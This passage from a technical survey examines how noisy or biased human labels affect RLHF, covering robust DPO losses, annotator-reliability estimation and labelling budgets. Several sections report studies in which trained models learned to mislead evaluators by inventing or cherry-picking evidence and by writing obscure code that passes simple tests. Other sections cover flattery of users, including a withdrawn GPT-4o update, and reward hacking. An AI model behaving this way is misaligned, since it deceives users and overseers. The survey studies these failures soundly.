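The clearest before-and-after comparison concerns answer labels, which give the correct result for a question, rather than preference labels. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, examined MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions that ask for a medical score based on a patient's notes. To produce the original answers, GPT-4 extracted facts from the notes and short programs calculated the scores. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27 per cent of the answers in the test set are wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Some mistakes were systematic. For instance, one program counted the same item twice when calculating a coma score.

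The researchers had five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers without seeing the originals, and generally kept a new answer if at least four agreed. They then trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones, and kept everything else the same. Both copies started at 28 per cent accuracy on 50 test questions that physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4 per cent, and the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9 per cent.

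The gap of 13.5 points overstates the usual benefit, because the researchers chose the 50 questions from those where the old and new answers differed most. On 887 test questions, the gap was 8.7 points, but that test used the recalculated answers as the standard, which favours the copy trained on them. The reported margin of error on the 13.5 points, about 3 points, is also too narrow for a test of only 50 questions, where 13.5 points is about seven questions.

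Some of the gain may come from learning when not to answer. The recalculated answers included "N/A" for about 6 per cent of the training questions, while the originals never rewarded a refusal. Questions with an "N/A" counted as maximal disagreement, so they were more likely to be among the 50.

Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether the original errors were harmless noise or pushed the model in a particular direction. Their results show that the errors did harm, but to learn whether they pushed the model in a particular direction, the researchers would need a third copy, trained on answers with the same share of errors placed at random. The original answers still improved the model. These answers matched the physicians on only 20 per cent of the 50 disputed questions, yet the model trained on answers from the same source reached 38.4 per cent.

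### Learning to convince the evaluator

When people reward answers that merely look right, training can make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using language models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general chat preferences. In the other task, the model wrote programs.

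The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. They had noticed that people checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and ten students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

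| | General reward model, passages | Task reward model, passages | Simple tests, programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose, and *The Policy Cliff* reports a 1.8-point fall for the general reward model. Where the models were wrong both before and after training, people became much more likely to accept the wrong answer. With the task reward model, they approved 41.0 per cent of these answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

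With the task reward model, people judging answers about passages did worse than chance. They had little chance to check the answers, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The result applies best to raters who work quickly and cannot verify what they read. It doesn't show how much of the problem began with human labels. The general reward model was trained on short chats, so it may have misjudged arguments about long passages even if its labels were sound. But because the trained model's answers misled both people and the reward model, asking the same people for more labels would probably have reinforced the behaviour.

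*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent. On a test about products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Flattery

Raters' preference for agreement with the user is an especially well-documented bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a model against preference models sometimes made it sacrifice truthfulness for agreement. Careful raters can share this bias, so neither hidden test questions nor a majority vote would reliably catch it.

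In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like a "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." He explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to support or confidence and too little to accuracy or suitable uncertainty.

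The withdrawal confirms that the behaviour was unwanted, but the episode is not a controlled test of rating errors, because an update can change many parts of training at once. It does illustrate a problem with measuring success by approval. A user may sincerely like an answer that supports a false belief, so a label can accurately record what the user liked and still be a poor guide to what would help. To catch this, developers have to test for flattery separately, with questions on which the user is wrong.

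### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

The most accurate reward model does not always produce the best language model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer factual questions and got the best results from moderately accurate reward models. But they scored the answers with other reward models, which were right only 70 to 78 per cent of the time. The most accurate reward models under test were right 69 to 77 per cent of the time, so the models used for scoring were hardly more reliable than the best ones being tested.

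*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better explanation. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. The language model also needs clearly different scores for the answers it actually gives. Suppose it gives one of two answers to every prompt, each half the time. A reward model that scores them 0.50 and 0.51 ranks them correctly but barely moves the language model towards the better one. The language model learns much faster from a reward model that scores them 0.2 and 0.8, even if that reward model misranks answers the language model hardly ever gives.

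Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the reward over the language model's own answers. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. In the example, the variance is 0.000025 for the first reward model and 0.09 for the second, which is 3,600 times as high. The lower limit on training time is therefore about 15 times as high for the first model as for the second.

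In their main experiment, the researchers again used a large reward model's scores as the truth. They made a perfectly accurate but ineffective reward model by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. It improved a 2.8-billion-parameter language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, however, the benefit from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model learned to produce outputs that they mistakenly scored too highly.

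Every label in this experiment was correct, so the results do not justify tolerating mislabelled data. The learned reward models were trained on different pairs of answers. One used only pairs that the language model had written itself, and another used only pairs from a public dataset. The model trained on public pairs was more accurate on public pairs, at 76.2 per cent against 63.0. On the language model's own answers, which are the ones that matter during training, the model trained on such answers was more accurate, at 66.0 per cent against 58.7, and also separated them more clearly. A reward model can therefore score higher on a standard test and still train a language model less well. For a project that pays for labels, choosing which answers to compare may matter as much as comparing them carefully.

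Errors on strong preferences may also matter more than errors on weak ones. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared several versions of DPO on data that AI systems had scored. One version predicted new preference labels about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest established method, but the best answers came from a less accurate version that was trained on strong preferences more often. A model that gets more weak preferences right but more strong ones wrong can be more accurate overall without giving better answers.

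### When a small model's labels beat people's

In some tests, labels from a weak model have worked better than the human labels they replaced. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30 per cent of the human labels in HH-RLHF, then had them label the remaining comparisons. Larger language models trained on only the most confident 30 per cent of these new labels did better than models trained on the human labels for all of those comparisons.

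The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers ran each experiment once and judged the results with a reward model, which may have the same biases as the small models. They also scored each language model by how often it improved on its own starting version. The starting versions had learned from different answers, depending on who labelled the answers, so the scores may not be fully comparable.

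Still, the small models could plausibly help because a model trained on tens of thousands of labels learns what they have in common, so many of the individual labelers' slips cancel out. Keeping only the labels the small models are confident about also removes close calls, where mistakes are most likely. The experiment suggests that a project can filter out random error in human labels, but not that it can do without those labels, since the small models learned from them. Filtering by confidence would not remove a bias that labelers share, because the more consistent the bias is, the more confident the small model will be in the labels that reflect it.

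## Learning methods that allow for unreliable feedback

Keeping only the labels that a small model is confident about removes some random error without requiring a theory of how people make mistakes. More formal methods assume, for example, that every label is equally likely to be wrong, that some people make more mistakes than others, or that people make more mistakes on some items. These methods can do harm when their assumptions are false, and tests with artificial errors seldom show this.

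### The same noise rate for every label

Training adjusts a model to minimize a number called the loss. For a preference label, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. A model that gives the better answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 on a correct label and 1.61 on a flipped one.

If a project knows the noise rate η, it can use a corrected loss instead:

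corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss(label) − η × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2η)

To see why this works, let L be the loss for the correct label of a pair and M the loss for the wrong one. A share 1 − η of the labels is correct and a share η is wrong, so the average corrected loss is

{(1 − η)[(1 − η)L − ηM] + η[(1 − η)M − ηL]} / (1 − 2η)

The terms in M cancel, which leaves L multiplied by (1 − η)² − η² in the numerator. That factor equals 1 − 2η, which is also the denominator, so the average is L, the loss with error-free labels. In the example, with η = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.24 for a correct label and 2.07 for a flipped one, and the average is again 0.22.

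The individual values are more spread out than before, however. Their variance is

η(1 − η)(M − L)² / (1 − 2η)²

The factor that multiplies (M − L)² is 0.14 at η = 0.1, 0.44 at η = 0.2, 6 at η = 0.4 and about 25 at η = 0.45. The formula divides by zero at η = 0.5 because the labels then contain no information.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the correction to DPO. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the language model is to write it than the starting model is, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the model to score preferred answers above rejected ones. For a simplified class of models, the researchers prove a guarantee that requires about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as it would with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4.

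The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive review in each of 10,000 pairs, then flipped 40 per cent of the labels. Ordinary DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on unflipped labels. The test suited the method because the flips were random and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

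The corrected loss pushes the model towards every recorded choice by η/(1 − 2η) more than ordinary DPO does, whether the label is right or wrong. Correct labels outweigh flipped ones only across many similar pairs, so a model that can memorise individual labels may learn the mistakes more firmly than it would with ordinary DPO.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, instead build the random flips into the model's prediction. Apart from a constant, their loss is

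−ln [(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)]

With the right η, this loss is still lowest when p is the true probability, so its average does not need to equal the clean loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss and set it aside because the two are not equal.

The two losses respond very differently to a label that contradicts the model. Suppose η = 0.2 and the model scores the answer labeled worse 5 points higher than the other. With ordinary DPO, the label pushes the scores with a strength of 0.99, out of a possible 1. The strength is 1.33 with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss and 0.02 with Wang and colleagues'. Such a weak push protects a good model from bad labels, but it also means that correct labels will hardly move a mistaken model.

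Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training. They used two datasets, each with 0, 20 and 40 per cent of the labels flipped on top of any existing errors. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, GPT-5 preferred the trained model's answers on average 71.4 per cent of the time after ordinary DPO, 84.7 per cent with the earlier correction and 85.9 per cent with the new one. For a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 65.9, 74.5 and 79.4 per cent.

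Correcting wrong labels may explain only part of these gains. On summaries without added flips, the new loss raised the Llama model's win rate from 72.2 to 86.3 per cent, but IPO reached 86.5 per cent without allowing for flips. IPO is an alternative to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two scores, so ordinary DPO may have done worse because it pushed the scores too far apart.

Projects rarely know the error rate η, but Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm with their loss. The proof assumes that every comparison has one answer that is certainly right. Suppose instead that nobody errs, and people prefer A to B by 70 to 30. If the project assumes η = 0.3, the loss is lowest at p = 1, so the model learns that everyone prefers A. This happens because a unanimous preference with 30 per cent of labels flipped would produce the same split.

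### People who differ in reliability

Suppose three people compare two answers, A and B. One person, who is right 90 per cent of the time, picks B. The other two, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, pick A. If they err independently and both answers were equally likely to be better, the first person's choice gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, for B. The other two choices together give odds of (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, for A. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 that B is better, even though the majority picked A.

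A project seldom knows these percentages, but it can estimate them with an alternating procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

1. Guess how reliable each person is.
2. Use these reliabilities to calculate the probability that each label is right, as in the example.
3. Set each person's reliability to the average of these probabilities over that person's labels, then repeat the second step until the numbers settle.

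The procedure works without an answer key because reliable people agree with one another more often. If two people are right with probabilities R₁ and R₂ and err independently, their rate of agreement, A₁₂, satisfies

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2R₁ − 1)(2R₂ − 1)

In the example, the reliable person agrees with each of the others 58 per cent of the time, and those two agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. These rates give (2R₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so R₁ = 0.9. But the calculation depends on telling 52 per cent from the 50 per cent expected by chance, and even with 2,500 shared items the margin of error is about 2 points either way. Reliabilities are easier to estimate when people are right more often.

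Many datasets have only one label per comparison, so there is no agreement to measure. RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, uses the language model in training as a second opinion. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p and the annotator is right with probability R, the probability that the label is right is

w = pR / [pR + (1 − p)(1 − R)]

With R = 0.9 and p = 0.05, w is 0.32. Training then favours the opposite choice, giving it a weight of 0.68 and the recorded choice 0.32. After each batch, the program moves R a tenth of the way towards the average w of that person's labels in the batch.

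One prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14. The answer labeled as better gave the right number, then invented further questions and answered some of them wrongly. The rejected answer gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was correct.

Cao and colleagues added the procedure to four training methods, DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, and used each with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. Win rates adjusted for length rose in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points and by 3.4 on average. The largest rise, from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent, was for Mistral with DPO.

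That largest gain depended on the settings. The researchers tried eight combinations of starting reliability and updating speed for Mistral with DPO, and the other seven produced gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points on the same benchmark. The training data did not record who gave each label, so the program estimated one reliability for the whole dataset. The gain therefore cannot come from distinguishing careful people from careless ones. With DPO and a single reliability, RE-PO fits the same flip formula as Wang and colleagues' loss, but estimates the noise rate during training.

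### Tests on real disagreement

Researchers mostly test these methods by flipping labels at random, which produces the kind of error many of the methods assume. MultiPref allows a more realistic test because it contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 people and records who gave each label. On this dataset, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent for Llama. The gains were similar when Cao and colleagues used a different language model as the judge.

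*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses MultiPref to test a method closer to Dawid and Skene's. For each possible right answer (A, B or a tie), the method estimates how often each person chooses each of the three, so it can allow for someone who avoids choosing between A and B. It then drops probable ties and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree.

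With the same Llama model, this method raised DPO's win rate from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from estimating people's reliability, which raised the win rate to 37.5 per cent without the extra weighting. The weighting alone raised it only to 35.8 per cent. Dropping the comparisons people had felt least confident about gave 36.1 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, the full method raised Llama's win rate by 2.9 points but lowered a Qwen model's by 1.1.

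Huang and colleagues also report gains on HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its annotators. They treated the first rating listed for each item as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. Raters did use the scale differently across the six positions, but these gains are poor evidence that the method can recognise reliable people.

These tests use real disagreement, but language models judged the outcome. The judges preferred the trained models' answers, which doesn't show that the labels the methods discounted were mistakes.

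### Errors that depend on the item

Giving each person a single noise rate still treats their errors as equally likely on every item, although people make more mistakes on hard ones. Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, a method that looks for ratings that differ from those of similar answers. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total work, like filling holes with earth from nearby piles.

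Here, one distribution consists of answers with their recorded ratings, and the other consists of the same answers with the reward model's predicted ratings. The cost of matching answer i in the first to answer j in the second is

C(i, j) = ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + loss(recorded rating of i, predicted rating of j)

where z(i) is a list of numbers that represents the content of answer i. Suppose ten similar answers have good ratings and an eleventh has a bad one. The model will probably predict a good rating for all eleven, so the bad rating has no cheap match. Ordinary optimal transport would have to match it anyway, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data and leaves the most expensive ratings out of training. The best κ was roughly one minus the noise rate, so a project still has to estimate that rate.

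Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in three datasets and tested the reward models on unflipped labels. Compared with ordinary training, the SelectiveRM training method reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against the resulting reward model scored slightly higher on the HarmBench safety test (0.745 against 0.727).

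Older methods had already achieved most of the reduction in error, with the best of them reaching errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062 on the three datasets. A version of SelectiveRM that ignored the similarity between answers, and left out the ratings that fitted the predictions worst, reached 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out badly fitting ratings, and comparing similar answers added only a little.

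### Choosing a method and checking what it removes

The available data limit which methods a project can use. To estimate each person's reliability, a project needs to know who gave each label and, preferably, to have several people judge the same items. It also needs enough labels from each person. Huang and colleagues found that most of the people with extremely low reliability estimates had labelled very few items, so those estimates were unreliable.

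If each item has only one label and the labellers aren't identified, a corrected loss is the simplest option, and the project can estimate η from a sample of items that experts check. If errors in that sample cluster on certain kinds of item, an item-dependent method makes sense. Training a model with plain DPO for comparison is also worthwhile, because results differ between studies. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss clearly beat DPO in Wang and colleagues' tests, but in Cao and colleagues' tests Llama's win rate was 37.3 per cent with that loss and 40.8 per cent with DPO.

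All these methods can mistake an unusual opinion for an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that RLHF implicitly assumes that combining labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues' method classed 29 per cent of comparisons as ties, against 12 per cent when everyone's vote counted equally. The researchers attribute the increase to ambiguity that equal voting had hidden, but people may have held firm, opposing views on some of the tied comparisons.

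To find out whether a robust method removes errors or opinions, a project can ask people to judge some comparisons twice, keep these out of training, and test only on the choices that people repeated, since few of those will be slips. The project then trains one model with the method and one without, and compares how well each predicts the choices of people who usually side with the majority and of people who often don't. If the method removes errors, the model trained with it should predict both groups' choices at least as well as the other model does. If its predictions are better for the majority but worse for the minority, the method is removing opinions.

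The comparison between ordinary and robust models has to use predicted probabilities, because accuracy can be the same even when one model's probabilities are much worse. Suppose 70 per cent of people consistently prefer A and the other 30 per cent consistently prefer B. An ordinary model gives A a probability of 0.70 and a robust one gives it 0.99. Both models pick A, so both are right 70 per cent of the time. But the average log loss is 0.61 for the ordinary model and 1.39 for the robust one. On the minority's choices alone, it is 1.20 for the ordinary model and 4.61 for the robust one.

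### Errors that everyone shares

If everyone makes the same mistake, no method can detect it from the labels alone. Suppose every labeller gives an answer with true value r a bonus b for sounding confident, so their choices depend only on r + b. The labels would be exactly the same if nobody were biased and confident answers really were better by b.

Estimating reliability can even give the lowest rating to the one person who is right. Suppose four people judge answers by how confident they sound, a fifth person looks up the facts, and the two standards disagree on 20 per cent of the pairs. The procedure will rate the four as nearly 100 per cent reliable and the fact-checker as about 80 per cent, then use the four's choice on every disputed pair.

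A second opinion from a language model helps only if the model does not share the bias. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to reduce biases towards length and style by making the reward model explain preferences with only a few factors. This could remove incidental patterns, but a bias that most labellers share explains many labels, so even a model with few factors is likely to keep it.

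An agent that also earns a task reward can use it to judge how reliable its teachers are. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended Advise, which needs to know a teacher's accuracy beforehand, to several teachers of unknown accuracy. Its Pac-Man agent compared each teacher's comments with what it had learned from the game's rewards. The accuracy of the eight simulated teachers ranged from 20 to 90 per cent, and the agent's estimates settled close to the true figures. It learned faster than an agent that assumed every teacher was right 80 per cent of the time. In separate runs with one teacher, a teacher who was right 20 per cent of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80 per cent of the time, because the agent learned to do the opposite of what the teacher advised.

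In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) also had the agent request feedback on the actions it was most uncertain about. This sped up learning in most of their tasks, which included controlling blood glucose in simulated patients. The teachers were again simulated, so neither experiment shows how well the method would work with people's errors, which tend to cluster.

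For chat answers, the outside evidence can come from checking facts or from pairs that differ only in the suspected feature. If two answers make the same claims and people choose the more confident one 82 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a confidence bonus of b = ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5 points. A project can subtract this bonus from the reward model's scores for confident answers if it has decided that confidence should not count in their favour.

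## Choosing between more labels, repeated labels and trained teachers

Software can correct some labeling errors afterwards, but it cannot recover information that careless labels never contained. A project with a fixed budget can get more information by having people judge more pairs, having several people judge the same pairs, or training people to judge better. To compare these options, the project needs a common unit of label quality.

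### What a noisy label is worth

The clean label, which a person would have given without slipping, is a convenient unit. Let d be the difference in score between two answers, and p the probability that a clean label favours the first. Fisher information measures how much one label narrows the estimate of d. It is the square of the rate at which the probability that the label favours the first answer changes with d, divided by the label's variance.

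In a close comparison, p is about one half. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, p then changes by 1/4 for each point of d, and the variance p(1 − p) is also 1/4, so a clean label carries (1/4)² / (1/4) = 1/4 of a unit. Random flips change the probability to η + (1 − 2η)p. This multiplies the rate of change by 1 − 2η but leaves the probability near one half, so the variance stays the same. The noisy label therefore carries a fraction of the clean label's information:

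value of a noisy label = (1 − 2η)² clean labels

| Noise rate η | Value of one label, close pair | Labels needed to match one clean label, close pair | The same, when 95 in 100 clean labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 25 | 127 |

The values in the last column are higher because, on a clear pair, an occasional flipped label looks the same as a label from the rare person who really disagrees. That column is about measuring the size of the difference between the two answers, though. Finding out which answer is better takes far fewer labels on a clear pair than on a close one.

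The formula assumes that flips are independent and equally likely in both directions, and that the learning method can use noisy labels efficiently. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theory for their corrected loss contains the same factor, and Im and Li's condition for tolerable noise implies nearly the same growth in the number of labels.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a large simulation in which noisy choices changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels. Performance still improved with more comparisons, following the same kind of curve as with clean labels, though the curve fitted the results slightly less closely. The paper suggests that the curve takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

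### New pairs or repeated labels

Suppose raters give the clean label 70 per cent of the time, each label costs one dollar, and new pairs cost nothing. (These figures and the training figures below are illustrative.) One label is then worth 0.4² = 0.16 clean labels.

If three people judge the same pair independently, their majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The three-label vote is worth (2 × 0.784 − 1)² = 0.32 clean labels, or about 0.11 per label used. The same three labels would have been worth 0.48 in total if spread over three different pairs.

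The project can recover part of the loss in two ways, though neither reaches 0.16 per label. Unanimous votes are right 93 per cent of the time and split votes only 70 per cent, so a learning method that takes the split into account gets about 0.12 per label. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree gives the same majority from 2.42 labels on average, or 0.13 per label.

Experiments with images support labelling more items once each, if the learning method can estimate how reliable each worker is. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, did this by comparing each worker's labels with the model's own predictions. In one test with ten kinds of image, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, so only about 28 per cent of labels were correct. For a fixed number of labels, the model still learned best when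 each image had one. The same was true with 35,000 real crowd labels of objects in photographs. However, with a standard method that can assess workers only on images that several of them labelled, results in the ten-category test improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.

According to Khetan and colleagues' theory, collecting one label per example is better than repeating labels when workers are right at least 82.5 per cent of the time. That threshold comes from an upper limit on the model's error, so repeated labels aren't necessarily better when workers are less accurate. In their experiments, single labels gave better results even at much lower accuracy.

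Repeated labels are better value when pairs are expensive. If producing a pair costs c dollars, single labels yield 0.16 / (1 + c) clean labels per dollar and majority votes of three yield 0.32 / (3 + c). These are equal when c is about 0.97, so majority votes are better value once a pair costs more than about as much as one label. Recordings of a real robot could easily cost that much.

Repeated labels are also worthwhile in test sets, because an error there distorts every later comparison between models. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, three experts judged each long answer, and the majority vote became the label. A project also needs more than one person to label some of the same items if it is to measure agreement or weight people's votes by reliability.

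A project does not have to collect the same number of labels for every item. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes simulations in which a program stopped collecting labels for an image once its confidence score for the answer was high enough. The program could then label about 50 per cent more images on the same budget in one comparison and 23 per cent more in another. Goh and Mueller's *ActiveLab* (2023) goes further by estimating, for each label, whether it would be more useful to relabel an old item or label a new one.

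### When training pays for itself

If training raises accuracy from 70 to 85 per cent, the value of a label rises from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.7² = 0.49. About 3,300 labels from trained raters are then worth as much as 10,000 from untrained ones. At one dollar per label, this saves about 6,700 dollars. With 20 raters, training is worthwhile if it costs less than about 335 dollars per person, including the time when they produce no usable labels.

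The next table shows what 10,000 dollars would buy if training cost 100 dollars per rater.

| Plan | Pairs labelled | Accuracy | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained label per pair | 10,000 | 70% | 1,600 |
| Majority of three untrained labels | 3,333 | 78.4% | 1,075 |
| Train 20 raters, one label per pair | 8,000 | 85% | 3,920 |

The break-even price depends heavily on how accurate raters are at the start and how many labels they will produce. Raters who are already right 84 per cent of the time, roughly the figure implied by 73 per cent agreement, have less to gain from training. Raising their accuracy to 90 per cent would save 28 per cent of the labels, or about 140 dollars per rater. A job of 1,000 labels would justify spending only a tenth as much on training as a job of 10,000, and any further benefit is lost when raters leave early.

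A project also cannot assume a gain of 15 points. Guided practice has produced large, lasting gains in robot teaching, but there is less evidence that it helps people who compare outputs.

Annotators' accuracy can also rise without training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that accuracy depends on the product of the annotator's sharpness, β, and the spread of the answers' true values. In the paper's model, average accuracy rises from 73 to 84 per cent when the square of that product rises from 2 to 10. A project could get the same gain with the same annotators by comparing answers whose true values are about 2.2 times as far apart.

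Labels on easier pairs can be less informative, however. If the goal is to learn how much one feature is worth, and people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the most informative pairs are about 2.4 points apart, where people choose the better answer 92 per cent of the time. Pairs that barely differ in the feature provide little information, and so do pairs so different that everyone agrees. Training avoids this problem because it makes the same pair more informative.

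Removing careless people can help as much as training the others. In Cai and Li's model of chatbot users, attentiveness replaces 1 − 2η, so a label from a user who is attentive to 30 per cent of items is worth 0.09 clean labels. If half the users are fully attentive and half click at random, pooling their labels without weights gives an average attentiveness of 0.5, so each label is worth 0.25 clean labels. Discarding the random users' labels leaves half as many, each worth 1, so the total information doubles.

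### What shared errors do to the sums

All these calculations fail if people's errors lean the same way. Suppose a project uses N close comparisons to estimate how many points a confident tone is worth, and the raters share a bias of b points in its favour. The typical error of the estimate is

√[b² + 4 / (N(1 − 2η)²)]

With 10,000 labels, η = 0.3 and no bias, the error is 0.05 points. A bias of 0.3 points raises it to 0.304, and spending another 90,000 dollars on labels would reduce it only to 0.300. Training that halved the bias would reduce it to 0.16 without any extra labels. No number of additional labels could do that, so the limit of 335 dollars per rater no longer applies.

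Training can also do harm. If it reduced random slips enough to raise accuracy to 85 per cent but also taught everyone to favour confident answers by 0.1 points, the typical error would be 0.10 points, twice that of untrained raters without the bias. Checking the raters' accuracy against the trainers' own labels would show only the improvement.

### What labels cost

Published prices for labels vary widely, so a project should time its own task. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers marked the opinions in short texts for about £0.41 per example, including the platform's fees. Each example had three labels, so one label cost about 14 pence. The crowd finished each batch within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. A self-hosted language model would have cost at most a quarter of a cent per example, and the most expensive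 commercial model considered about 36 cents.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of human preference labels at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. Some of the annotators were the paper's authors, who worked unpaid, so a company that paid all its annotators might spend more per pair.

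Experts cost far more than the average AI trainer. *Multimodal RewardBench* paid its specialists $250 an hour. Mercor, which recruits AI trainers, gives their average pay in early 2026 as about $31 an hour, with a range from $12 to more than $200 (*AI Trainer Salary*). A five-minute judgement therefore costs about $2.60 at the average rate and $21 at the specialists' rate, before any agency's fee.

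### A few experts or a large crowd

For reducing random error, one label from an expert who never errs is worth about 6.3 labels from crowd raters who are right 70 per cent of the time. If a crowd label costs one dollar, the expert's label is worth up to about 6.30 dollars. At 21 dollars, the expert would be the better buy only if the crowd were right less than 61 per cent of the time. The case for experts is stronger when the crowd cannot tell a plausible answer from a correct one, because more crowd labels would repeat the mistake.

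*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested this kind of trade-off at equal cost. The researchers priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10, both arbitrary figures, and trained models on five tasks with two possible answers. For budgets up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best. A mixture was best from $256 to just under $1,024, and above $1,024 only good labels were worth buying.

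If the weak labels had contained only random errors, the type of label that gave more information per dollar should have been the better choice at every budget. Instead, the better choice changed with the budget, which suggests that some of the weak labels' errors did not cancel out. According to the paper, a small budget also buys too few good examples to train the model fully. The paper's thresholds depend on the chosen prices, so they should not be applied to other projects.

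*Skywork-Reward-V2* likewise supports prioritising data quality at large scale. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its starting data barely improved the reward model, while adding curated data kept improving it. However, that comparison did not hold cost equal or test experts against a crowd.

MultiPref would allow a more direct test. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that each comparison in MultiPref has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Researchers could train one model on a small set of expert labels and another on as many crowd labels as the same money would buy, then test both on answers that neither group had judged.

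### Asking people for less

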